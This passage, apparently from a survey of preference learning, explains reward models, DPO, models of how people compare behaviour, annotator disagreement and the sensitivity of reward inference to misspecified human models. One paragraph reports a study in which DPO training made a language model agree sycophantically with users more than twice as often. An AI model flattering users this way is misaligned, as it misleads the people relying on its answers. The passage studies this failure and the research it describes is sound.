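The penalty weight determines how strongly the scores affect the language model. At κ = 0.1, a score gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by e⁵, or about 148. If annotators pick one answer 62% of the time, the trained model may therefore almost never give the other.

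In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = κ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + κ log Z

Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

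loss = −log σ(κ log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − κ log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

Developers can minimise this loss directly by adjusting the language model. The model starts out identical to the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by eight, the loss at κ = 0.1 falls to 0.59.

DPO still assumes that people choose by the softmax rule, and this causes trouble when one answer wins every comparison in the data. Softmax gives that answer a probability of 100% only if the gap between the two answers' scores is infinite, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Raheja and Pochhi describe an alternative, identity preference optimisation, which aims for a fixed gap instead.

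### What developers have kept

The Bradley–Terry loss is still standard. *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls reward models with a single score the standard interface in RLHF, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) includes the loss in its account of the usual recipe. The choices no longer always come from people. The same paper says that human annotators, a prompted language model or both usually supply them. *RRC* (2026) distinguishes reward models that give a score from a second common type, generative reward models, which write out a judgement in words.

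Some developers apply the formula to pairs of answers that nobody chose between. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, treats DPO as a way to improve a model's abilities rather than to fit human preferences. Many of its training pairs have one answer from a 32-billion-parameter language model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the larger model's answer always counts as chosen. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes training another model on the same kind of pairs. For these pairs, σ is still useful as a smooth way to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the other, although it is no longer the probability of anybody's choice.

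This kind of training can still make a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before. Training only on pairs from a strong and a weak model led to a higher rate than training only on pairs judged by GPT.

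### What do people compare when they judge behaviour?

For clips of behaviour, a learner also has to assume which quantity people compare. Most methods assume it is the clip's partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead. In this context, regret measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

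regret = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a))

V*(s) is the value of acting perfectly from state s, and Q* is the optimal Q-value, as before. The softmax rule still applies, and lower regret is better.

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split. But after the second clip the van is seven steps away, so the best total return it can reach is −9 instead of −5. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

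To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, in which players lost money with each step, earned $50 for reaching the destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip.

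| Model of people's choices | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial-return model, though neither predicted them very well. It also needed less data to learn a good reward function. With large datasets, both models always led to nearly optimal driving, but the researchers had collected extra comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those comparisons, the partial-return model produced policies worse than random driving.

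One reason is that adding a constant to every step's reward does not change the difference between the partial returns of two clips of the same length. Changing the reward per step from −1 to +1, for example, raises both totals equally, so the predicted choice stays the same. But a van that receives +1 for every step can collect more reward by never arriving.

The experiment does not show that people judge the quality of decisions, because every move in the game had a predictable result. When results are predictable, comparing regret between clips with the same starting point is equivalent to comparing the rewards so far plus the value of where each clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a model in which people make the second comparison, valuing the end of each clip by what they expect to follow. The two kinds of model differ when luck is involved.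 For example, someone who judges decisions may prefer a clip of a person declining a lottery ticket, while someone who judges outcomes prefers a clip of a person winning the lottery.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that training and instructions can change which quantity people compare. Teaching people to calculate either partial return or regret, with ten people in each group, made their choices fit that model better. When the trained people moved to an unfamiliar game, only the training in partial return still had a significant effect. Even with that training, people's choices fit partial return less well than untrained people's choices fit regret, so regret seems closer to what people do naturally.

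Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking nine people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved their choices significantly towards partial return, compared with asking which path they preferred. Asking about "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version with random tunnels, a question meant to make people consider where a path led moved their choices towards regret instead. These groups were small, but the results suggest that designers should test a question before assuming what its answers measure.

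If a learner assumes that people don't look ahead when they do, it can mistake a means for an end. For example, the woman from the café might prefer a clip that ends with her joining the queue at B, because coffee will follow. A learner that counts only the rewards inside the clip may infer that she enjoys queueing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines this risk.

The distinction currently matters less for language models because most RLHF treats a whole answer as one action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this removes most of the difference between the models of human choice. The distinction would matter again for an AI agent that works through many steps, and *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) offers one method for such cases. Under the soft Bellman equation, the logarithm of an action's probability equals β(Q − V), or −β times the action's regret. The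 method therefore replaces regret with the policy's own log-probabilities and, like DPO, trains the policy without a separate reward model.

### Annotators who want different things

A reward model gives each answer one score, but the annotators whose choices it learns from may disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer answer B by 4 units, on a scale that means the same for everyone. The first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second group 2% of the time, so A gets 45% of all choices. The reward model therefore gives B the higher score, although most annotators prefer A.

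Now suppose the majority prefers A by 2 units. A gets 54% of the choices and the higher score, although B still has the higher average utility. The pooled score therefore does not consistently follow either the majority or the average. Strong preferences count for more than weak ones, but their effect is limited because a person can choose an answer at most 100% of the time.

With three or more answers, the pooled choices may not fit any set of scores. Suppose half the annotators value three answers at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half value them equally. Together they choose the first over the second 69% of the time, and the second over the third equally often. A single softmax chooser with those odds would choose the first over the third 83% of the time, but the annotators together do so only 74% of the time, even though each of them follows softmax exactly.

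A reward model trained on equal data for every pair of answers ranks them by their average win rate, as the near-duplicate descriptions of Paris illustrated. Halpern and colleagues identify this ranking as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that annotators who understand the rule could label strategically to change the result. DPO has these problems too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it has no "theory of whose preferences count".

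Pooled comparisons can hide disagreement between annotators. If annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, they may all have the same slight preference for A, or 60% may be certain of A and 40% certain of B. When each person answers once, the two cases produce the same data. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot in general reveal the different types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

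Recording who gave each label helps with part of the problem. *PEBS* (2026) notes that annotators use a 0–100 rating scale differently, and that the usual training objective discards their identities. The paper corrects for each annotator's use of the scale. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) instead learns one reward function for annotators who differ in rationality. A single reward function is reasonable if annotators disagree because some are more careful than others, but not if they want different things.

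### A separate β for each kind of feedback

The same person may give some kinds of feedback more reliably than others. For example, guiding a robot arm with a joystick is harder than choosing between two clips. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a robot should use a separate β for each kind of feedback. To estimate β, they told people which rewards to aim for and looked at how well those people did. This calibration separates β from the scale of the rewards.

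In simulations, overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person prefers the 30 cm path to the 20 cm path by 1 unit but picks the 20 cm path by mistake. If the robot assumes β = 1, it calculates that this choice is 1.9 times as likely from an indifferent person as from one with the true preference. If it assumes β = 5, the ratio is 75. Underestimating β mainly makes the robot cautious, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring in that direction.

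The value of β also affects which kind of feedback the robot should ask for. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when the simulated people were very reliable, as in the laptop example, but less informative when they were unreliable. An unreliable demonstrator chooses almost at random from a huge set of paths, many of which reveal nothing about what the robot is trying to learn. In a comparison, the robot can make sure that both paths are relevant.

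Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations through a deliberately slippery control interface. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from these demonstrations, and helped especially when the robot could choose which feedback to request. It made little difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample is very small, but the result matches the simulations.

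Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a separate β for each feature of a path in each comparison. If a person is watching only the distance to the laptop, β is positive for that feature and zero for the others. The robot cannot learn these values from the answers alone, because each β is always multiplied by the feature's weight in the reward function. Instead, it tells the person which features to focus on and assumes that the person complies. In a user study, this guidance significantly improved the robot's estimates of what people wanted.

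### Response times

People usually decide faster when their preference is stronger, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. Response times can therefore help a machine measure how strong a preference is when it is so strong that the person almost never errs.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version of that model in which the choice probabilities follow softmax with β = 1. For a gap of d, the average response time is tanh(d/2)/(2d), in the model's units.

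| Gap | Chooses the better option | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.06 |

Between gaps of 4 and 8, the choices barely change, but the response time halves. Combining the two gives a simple estimate:

gap = (share choosing A − share choosing B) / (2 × average response time)

For the middle row, this is 0.964/0.241, or 4. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* that response times add the most information when preferences are strong.

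The estimate depends on knowing how cautious a person is, since a cautious person takes longer over every choice. In RLHF, annotators also have to read the answers, and long answers take longer to read whether or not they like them. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a loss function designed to keep small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned rewards, but this would not make reading time a measure of preference.

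### Lowering β for suspect answers

Tiffany Horter and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set a separate β for each comparison according to whether the annotator's choice looks biased. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The formula is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. On the larger of their two datasets, Horter and colleagues used θ = 0.4 and k = 30. A choice with D = 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The Bradley–Terry loss becomes −log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))), so a choice with a very low β has little effect on the scores.

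The judge assesses the annotator's choice as well as the question. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and many say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An annotator who avoids this tempting error provides useful evidence, so the method keeps β high for that choice. The benefit disappeared when Horter and colleagues based β on the question alone.

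The two datasets were BRU, with 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, and CogBias, with about 29,000 test cases on 29 biases after exclusions. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. They simulated biased annotators, without using human ones, by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model.

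The language model was correct 42.4% of the time on CogBias before this training. The table shows the results after training, including those for other proportions of biased labels.

| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, with three biased labels per correct one, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β. It also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions that difference was not statistically significant.

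Other fixed values of β did as badly as 1. When three of the four labels favour the biased answer, any fixed β gives that answer the higher score, and changing β only changes the size of the gap. If each label has its own β, the correct answer can score higher. For example, when the one correct label has a β of 0.95 and the three biased labels have 0.05 each, the loss is lowest with the correct answer about 2.6 units ahead.

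The result therefore depends on the judge. On CogBias, the judge correctly identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. The method improved on a fixed β by over 80 points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which its accuracy was below 55%. Horter and colleagues also corrected the judge, using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which it was consistently wrong and reversing its verdicts for those types.

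Every pair in these datasets contained one answer known to be correct and one known to be biased. Human annotators often compare answers that are both partly right, and may prefer one for reasons that a judge mistakes for bias. The experiment is good evidence that the method can limit the damage from biases a judge recognises, but it did not test how well a judge recognises bias in real annotators' choices.

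## What happens when people err systematically but the model expects noise?

Horter and colleagues tried to detect biased answers and give them less weight. Most learning algorithms instead apply the softmax rule to everyone, so they treat a systematic bias as either random error or a real preference. Researchers agree that this can lead a machine to misjudge what someone wants, but they disagree about how often it does, partly because they measure the error in different ways.

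### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

In *Human irrationality*, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan put many biases into a common form. They start from the Bellman equation of a perfect planner, in which the value of a state is the value of the best action available there:

V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

The maximum is over the actions a, and the sum is over the possible next states s′. Each bias changes one part of the equation, and a number sets how strong the bias is.

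| Bias | What changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The maximum | An average weighted by softmax probabilities replaces it |
| Illusion of control | Transition probabilities | Raise each to the power n, then rescale |
| Optimism or pessimism | Transition probabilities | Multiply each by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescale |
| Loss aversion | Rewards | A gain of x counts as log(1 + x), a loss of x as −c log(1 + x) |
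| Attention to peaks only | The sum of present and future | The larger of the present reward and a weighted average of present and future |
| Myopia | Discounting | Lower γ, or plan only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounting | Use (R + V) / (1 + kV) in place of R + γV |

Suppose an action works 80% of the time. Under the illusion of control with n = 2, the person plans as if it worked 94% of the time. The bias reverses when n is below 1, and at n = 0.1 the person plans as if it worked only 53% of the time. An optimist with ω = 1 who has an even chance of gaining 1 or nothing acts as if the chance of gaining were 73%. This calculation applies the softmax rule to outcomes instead of the person's actions.

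Myopia and hyperbolic discounting both give later rewards less weight. A person with a low γ still sticks to her plans, but hyperbolic discounting can make people change their minds. Under ordinary, exponential discounting, a reward t steps away has a weight of γᵗ. Under hyperbolic discounting its weight is 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. With k = 1, someone deciding whether to join weights these by 1, 1/2 and 1/3:

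−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

This is better than going home, which is worth 0, so she joins. Once she has paid, exercise is the next step, and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Now she would rather go home. Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal, because the passing of a step multiplies the weights of all later rewards by the same factor. It is the only form of discounting with this property, so people who plan only a fixed number of steps ahead can change their minds too. (The one-step formula for hyperbolic discounting in the table cannot produce the reversal, since it values joining by what she will in fact choose to do next.)

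A woman who discounts hyperbolically may buy a gym membership planning to exercise, then turn around at the gym door and go home. A learner that assumes exponential discounting and softmax noise has to treat either the purchase or the trip home as a mistake, or infer that she likes owning a gym card. Knowing that she discounts hyperbolically would not fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate proved that hyperbolic discounters' behaviour generally contains too little information about their rewards to identify the right optimal policy. It is also unclear what "optimal" should mean for her, since she wants a different policy at the gym door than she did when she joined.

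### Worse than no data

Chan and colleagues tested the effect of these biases using simulated people. Real people have a mixture of biases that experimenters can't set, and experimenters can't find out people's true rewards without first assuming something about those biases.

The researchers generated 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards, and each reward could take four values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner was given up to 30 steps of behaviour and used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each candidate. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and giving every candidate a probability of 1/64 regardless of the behaviour would score 4.16.

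A learner that used the softmax rule with β = 10 for everybody did much worse than one given the correct model of each person's bias. It did so badly that ignoring people's behaviour could be better. The type of bias mattered much less than whether the learner had the right model of it.

An example from their grid world, with numbers added, shows how more data can make a learner's inference worse. Suppose a nearby reward is worth 1, and the learner initially thinks a distant one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. It is actually worth 4, but the person plans only a few steps ahead, so she goes to the nearby reward without considering the distant one. A softmax learner with β = 1 calculates that she would do this 50% of the time if the rewards were equal and 4.7% of the time if the distant one were worth 4. The probability it assigns to the correct value, 4, falls from 50% to 8.7% after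 one trip and to less than 1% after two. A learner that knew how far ahead she plans would stay at 50%, because she would make the same trips whichever value the distant reward had.

Some of the damage in the simulations may come from fixing β at 10, which in the example would reduce the probability of the truth to almost zero after one trip. A lower β would only slow this decline, as with the overlooked peanuts.

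An imperfect model of the person's bias was enough for the learner to avoid most of the harm. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed softmax noise. Confusing the two kinds of myopia in the table, a low discount rate and a short planning horizon, also did less harm than ignoring myopia.

### How a bias can help

When the learner had the right model, some biased people revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational ones. In the random MDPs, this happened for every bias except loss aversion, at one or more strengths of the bias. With 30 steps of behaviour, optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative, followed by the "illusion of control" with n = 0.1 (which at this setting means exaggerating the role of chance), then softmax noise with β = 10. These were the best of several settings for each bias.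 Many of the other settings, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse.

A learner can tell two reward functions apart only if they lead to different behaviour. In the café example, a softmax chooser's mistakes revealed the size of a preference. A bias with no randomness can help too. In one grid, a rational person always walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so her route shows which value it has.

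Chan and colleagues found the same thing in a driving simulation. A driver has to merge into a lane with two slower cars while trying to keep up her speed, and the learner must infer which of four weights she puts on speed. The last column below converts the log loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the learner gave to the true weight.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Probability of the true weight |
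|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Guessing among the four candidate weights gives a log loss of 1.386, so the learner found out almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead, because she merged between the two cars whatever her weight on speed. The more short-sighted drivers merged if they cared little about speed and went off the road to overtake if they cared enough. The scores are consistent with two of the four weights leading to overtaking at a horizon of 3 and only one at a horizon of 5. At a horizon of 3, either behaviour would then leave two candidates, for a log loss of log 2, or 0.693. At a horizon of 5, overtaking would identify the weight and merging would leave three candidates, for an average log loss of ¾ log 3, or 0.824.

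The learner in this test knew exactly how many steps ahead each driver planned. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might learn to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly to help a robot, but their study had no human participants. The practical value of their result depends on whether designers can model real people's biases well enough.

### How good does the human model have to be?

No model of people will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a small error in the human model leads to a small error in the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

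Write π for the way the person really chooses, π̂ for the way the learner assumes she chooses, θ for the true numbers in her reward function, and θ̂ for the numbers the learner infers. The learner picks the θ̂ that makes her actions most probable under π̂. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(π, π̂) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π̂(a))

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the person takes actions that the model considers unlikely. They measure the error in the rewards by the squared distance ‖θ̂ − θ‖².

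The discouraging theorem applies to any problem with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. Take any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any ε above zero, however small. There is then a possible person for whom D(π, π̂) < ε in every state and for every reward function, and whose most likely actions are exactly those the learner saw, but for whom

‖θ̂ − θ‖² > ½ × (the largest possible squared distance between two reward functions)

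For example, suppose a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and she prefers low settings if θ is near 0 and high settings if θ is near 1. The learner sees her choose 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose also that people with θ near 0, and nobody else, are oddly drawn to a very narrow interval around 1. Then her choice is actually evidence that θ is near 0. The interval can be so narrow that such people rarely choose a setting in it, which keeps the divergence tiny. The proof constructs a quirk like this around every action in the data. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because her quirks would have to match the actions the learner happened to observe.

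Their encouraging theorem excludes such quirks by requiring strong log-concavity. As θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. Roughly, once an action has started to become less likely as θ rises, it must not become more likely again. Under this condition,

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π, π̂)]

The left side averages over possible datasets, and the right side averages over the states the person visits under her true reward. Halving the error in the human model halves the upper bound on the expected squared error in the rewards.

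Suppose the learner has plenty of data. It selects θ̂ over the true θ because θ̂ fits the person's actions better. But θ̂ cannot fit them better than her real policy does, so its advantage over θ is at most D(π, π̂). The curvature condition makes that advantage at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ‖², and combining the two inequalities gives the bound.

Suppose a person chooses between two buttons, and the top one is worth 1 more to her. She also has a slight bias towards the top of the screen, equivalent to an extra 0.1 of utility. She presses the top button 75.0% of the time, while a softmax model without the bias predicts 73.1%, so the divergence is about 0.001. The learner infers a gap of 1.1, a squared error of 0.01. If the gap could be anything between −3 and 3, c is about 0.041, and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.046. The limit is looser when larger gaps are possible, because larger gaps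 make choices more predictable and c shrinks towards zero.

Strong log-concavity can fail without any unusual behavior. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of going up falls and then rises as θ increases.

They also derived limits on the divergence itself for two biases. If the person and the model differ only in their discount rates, γ and γ̂, the divergence is at most

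2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̂ − γ| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ))

A similar formula covers false beliefs about the effects of actions. Both limits grow in proportion to the bias, but they can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500, whereas the divergence for the two buttons is 0.001.

### Tests with ten players

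Experiments therefore show better than the formulas how large the errors are in practice. In three simulated grids, Hong and colleagues had a learner infer the value of a goal from people who underestimated how often they would slip, or who were myopic. The error in the inferred value rose as the person diverged further from the model, but at a slowing rate. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, where the learner had to infer the pad's location from simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning the game.

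Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten human players. The game set the goal, so the researchers knew what the players were aiming for and avoided the difficulty that led Chan and colleagues to use only simulated people. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players' pooled games and used it as the demonstrator. The learner's model was a mixture of this human policy and a nearly perfect one. As the human share rose, both the divergence and the error in the inferred position fell, and a small error in the model never caused a large error in the result.

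This is encouraging evidence about a real bias that nobody designed. But the learner had only one number to infer, and its model improved by mixing in the same policy it was trying to match. If a designer corrects one bias but overlooks another, the learner's inferences may not become more accurate as steadily.

### What the softmax model tolerates

In 2023, Skalse and Abate asked which errors in the human model can never change the conclusions that matter. They assumed unlimited data and placed no restrictions on the reward function. Their strict standard required the inferred rewards to produce the same ranking of every possible policy as the true rewards.

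By this standard, the softmax model tolerates any error in β but no other error. A wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, so the ranking stays the same. The model even tolerates a β that differs from one reward function to another, as it would if people took more care over some goals than others. Ghosal and colleagues found that, with limited data, a wrong β still makes a learner too confident or too cautious. A wrong β also matters if a machine has to weigh one person's wants against another's, since that depends on the size of the rewards.

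A looser standard requires only that the true and inferred rewards have the same optimal policies. By this standard, the softmax model works for anyone who takes every action some of the time and the best action most often. For example, a person with a fixed error rate of one half chooses among options worth 2, 1 and 0 with probabilities of 67%, 17% and 17%, as before. A softmax learner correctly infers that the first option is best, but wrongly infers that she is indifferent between the other two. A machine relying on these inferences would serve her well while the first option lasted, but would then have no basis for choosing between the others.

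A model that assumes perfect choice allows no errors by either standard, so the softmax rule improves on it. But many of the biases in the table change which action a person takes most often. The short-sighted walker who always goes to the nearby reward, for example, fails both standards.

### An almost correct discount rate

A yes-or-no standard cannot distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore use a distance between reward functions. They remove differences that never affect behaviour, such as potential shaping, rescale both functions to the same length, and halve the remaining distance. The result is 0 if the two functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance also limits how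 much a machine can lose, relative to what is at stake, by pursuing one function when the other is correct.

They proved that if the learner's discount rate differs at all from the person's, no guarantee better than 0.5 on this measure is possible. This holds for perfect choice, softmax choice and the soft Bellman equation, in any environment in which actions make a difference. The same is true if the learner's transition probabilities differ from the person's.

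A small example shows where the trouble comes from. A woman can walk straight to work, which has a reward of 1, or go through a park, with one reward for entering it and another for leaving. In fact she is indifferent to the park, so both of those are 0. Her discount rate is 0.9 and her β is 1, so she walks straight to work 73% of the time. A machine that knows β but assumes a discount rate of 0.89 correctly infers that the direct route is worth 1 more to her than the park route. Even if it also knows that the direct route is worth exactly 1, the rewards in the park could be anything that satisfies

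entering + 0.89 × leaving = 0

| Reward for entering | Reward for leaving | Park route at 0.89 | Park route at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −17.8 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −178 | 200 | 0 | 2 |

All three rows fit her behaviour perfectly at the machine's discount rate. But at her own rate, the last row makes the park route worth 2, twice as much as the direct one. If the machine settles on that row and then plans for her at a rate of 0.9, it will take her through the park. If it had used the correct rate from the start, it could still have shifted rewards between entering and leaving, but every reward function that fitted would have favoured the direct route. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 leaves the same problem, though the misleading rewards have to be ten times as large.

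If the machine also plans at 0.89 in the same streets, its two errors cancel and it walks straight to work. In general, a softmax learner that plans with the same assumptions it used for inference, in the same environment, will take the person's most frequent actions. It therefore imitates her, copying her biases along with her goals. The errors may no longer cancel when the machine corrects its assumptions or moves to a new environment, which is usually why people want to learn rewards.

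Errors in transition probabilities cause trouble in the same way. Suppose the machine uses a 50% probability that a customer at café B gets a window seat, when the true probability is 51%. If the reward is 102 with a window seat and −98 without one, the machine calculates an average of 2, when the true average is 4. It therefore cannot distinguish these rewards from a reward of 2 with or without the window seat.

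Skalse and Abate also proved that no guarantee holds if the person's policy changes by even an arbitrarily small amount, whatever the cause. If two options are worth 0.01 and 0, a softmax chooser with β = 1 takes the better one 50.25% of the time, so a tiny bias towards the other option can make the learner rank them in the wrong order. Skalse and Abate concede that this is not very worrying when so little is at stake. But ruling out small rewards doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward function as large as one likes without changing behaviour.

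### Which guarantee applies?

The misleading rewards in the park are enormous and almost cancel out. A learner that favours small rewards, as many Bayesian methods do, would choose the row of zeros. If no reward could be larger than 10, the wrong discount rate could add at most 0.1 to the park route, too little to overtake a direct route worth 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions could soften their results, provided that the true one stays within the limits. Their 2023 paper gives the example of rewards attached to a single transition, for which the discount rate does not affect which policies are optimal. In that paper they also expected that nearly equal discount rates would usually lead to similar rankings. Their later theorem does not contradict this, because a guarantee must also cover unusual cases.

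The assumptions of Hong and colleagues exclude the problem in the park. Suppose the machine knows that entering the park has a reward of 0 and leaving it a reward of 2, and has to learn only the reward for the direct route. The park route is worth 1.8 to the woman. If she still walks straight to work 73% of the time, the direct route must be worth 2.8. A machine with a discount rate of 0.89 values the park route at 1.78 and so infers 2.78. The error of 0.01 in the discount rate now shifts the inferred reward by 0.02, whereas it could reverse her inferred preference when the rewards were free to vary.

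Skalse and Abate object that most real data fit many reward functions, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that the data, interpreted with the correct human model, fit one best. They also call strong log-concavity opaque and point out that Hong and colleagues do not establish when to expect it. Finally, they object to using the squared distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward leaves a person's preferences unchanged but can produce a large distance, while two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together but represent opposite preferences.

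Hong and colleagues accept much of this. They treat ambiguity as a separate problem, give their own example in which log-concavity fails, and warn that relying on the bound when it does not apply could lead to catastrophically bad inferences. They chose to compare the rewards directly because a small disagreement between two reward functions can always produce a large difference in performance in some environment.

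The disagreement is therefore mainly about which learners the mathematics describes. If a designer has a few meaningful features, such as distance from a laptop, and data that determine their weights, the linear bound is the more relevant result, although it still requires log-concavity. If the reward function can assign any number to any transition, as a large neural network nearly can, the misleading solutions are available, and the learner avoids them only if it tends to select other solutions. Neither result gives much assurance when people's biases are large. For the walker who never considers the distant reward, the human model is far from the truth, so even the linear bound allows a large error.

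*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both the ambiguity of rewards and errors in the human model in one framework, and provides tools for working out which errors a new human model would be robust to.

A recent result avoids some of the objections to both sides. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have a learner choose the environments in which a person demonstrates a task. It goes through all the available environments in turn, then returns to those that would reveal most about the parts of the reward function it knows least. The reward function must be a weighted sum of known features, with a limit on the size of the weights. The researchers measure how much a policy loses by following the inferred reward function, rather than comparing reward functions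 directly. If the person follows the soft Bellman equation with a known β, doubling the number of rounds of demonstrations roughly halves this loss across all the available environments. Otherwise the guarantee still holds, with an added error proportional to how far the person's behaviour falls short of that standard. A slight bias therefore does limited harm, but the added error could be large for someone who regularly misses the best option.

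People who are still learning a task are a harder case because their errors change as they improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) derives general limits on the error in the inferred rewards if such a person follows the softmax rule. These limits depend on how often she visits each state. But the paper points out that the softmax assumption does not describe bounded rationality, because to follow the rule exactly she would have to know the value of every action, which she is still trying to learn.

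## Can a machine learn a person's biases and goals together?

A machine that assumes the wrong bias can do worse than one that ignores a person's behaviour, and no designer knows all of people's biases. An obvious alternative is for the machine to learn from data both how a person plans and what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a machine cannot infer either from behaviour alone, however much it observes. Researchers who have since made progress have all given the machine some further assumption or information about people.

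### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into her policy π:

p(R) = π

In this setup, the machine already knows π perfectly. It can predict what she will do in every situation, so watching her would teach it nothing more. Its task is to split π back into p and R.

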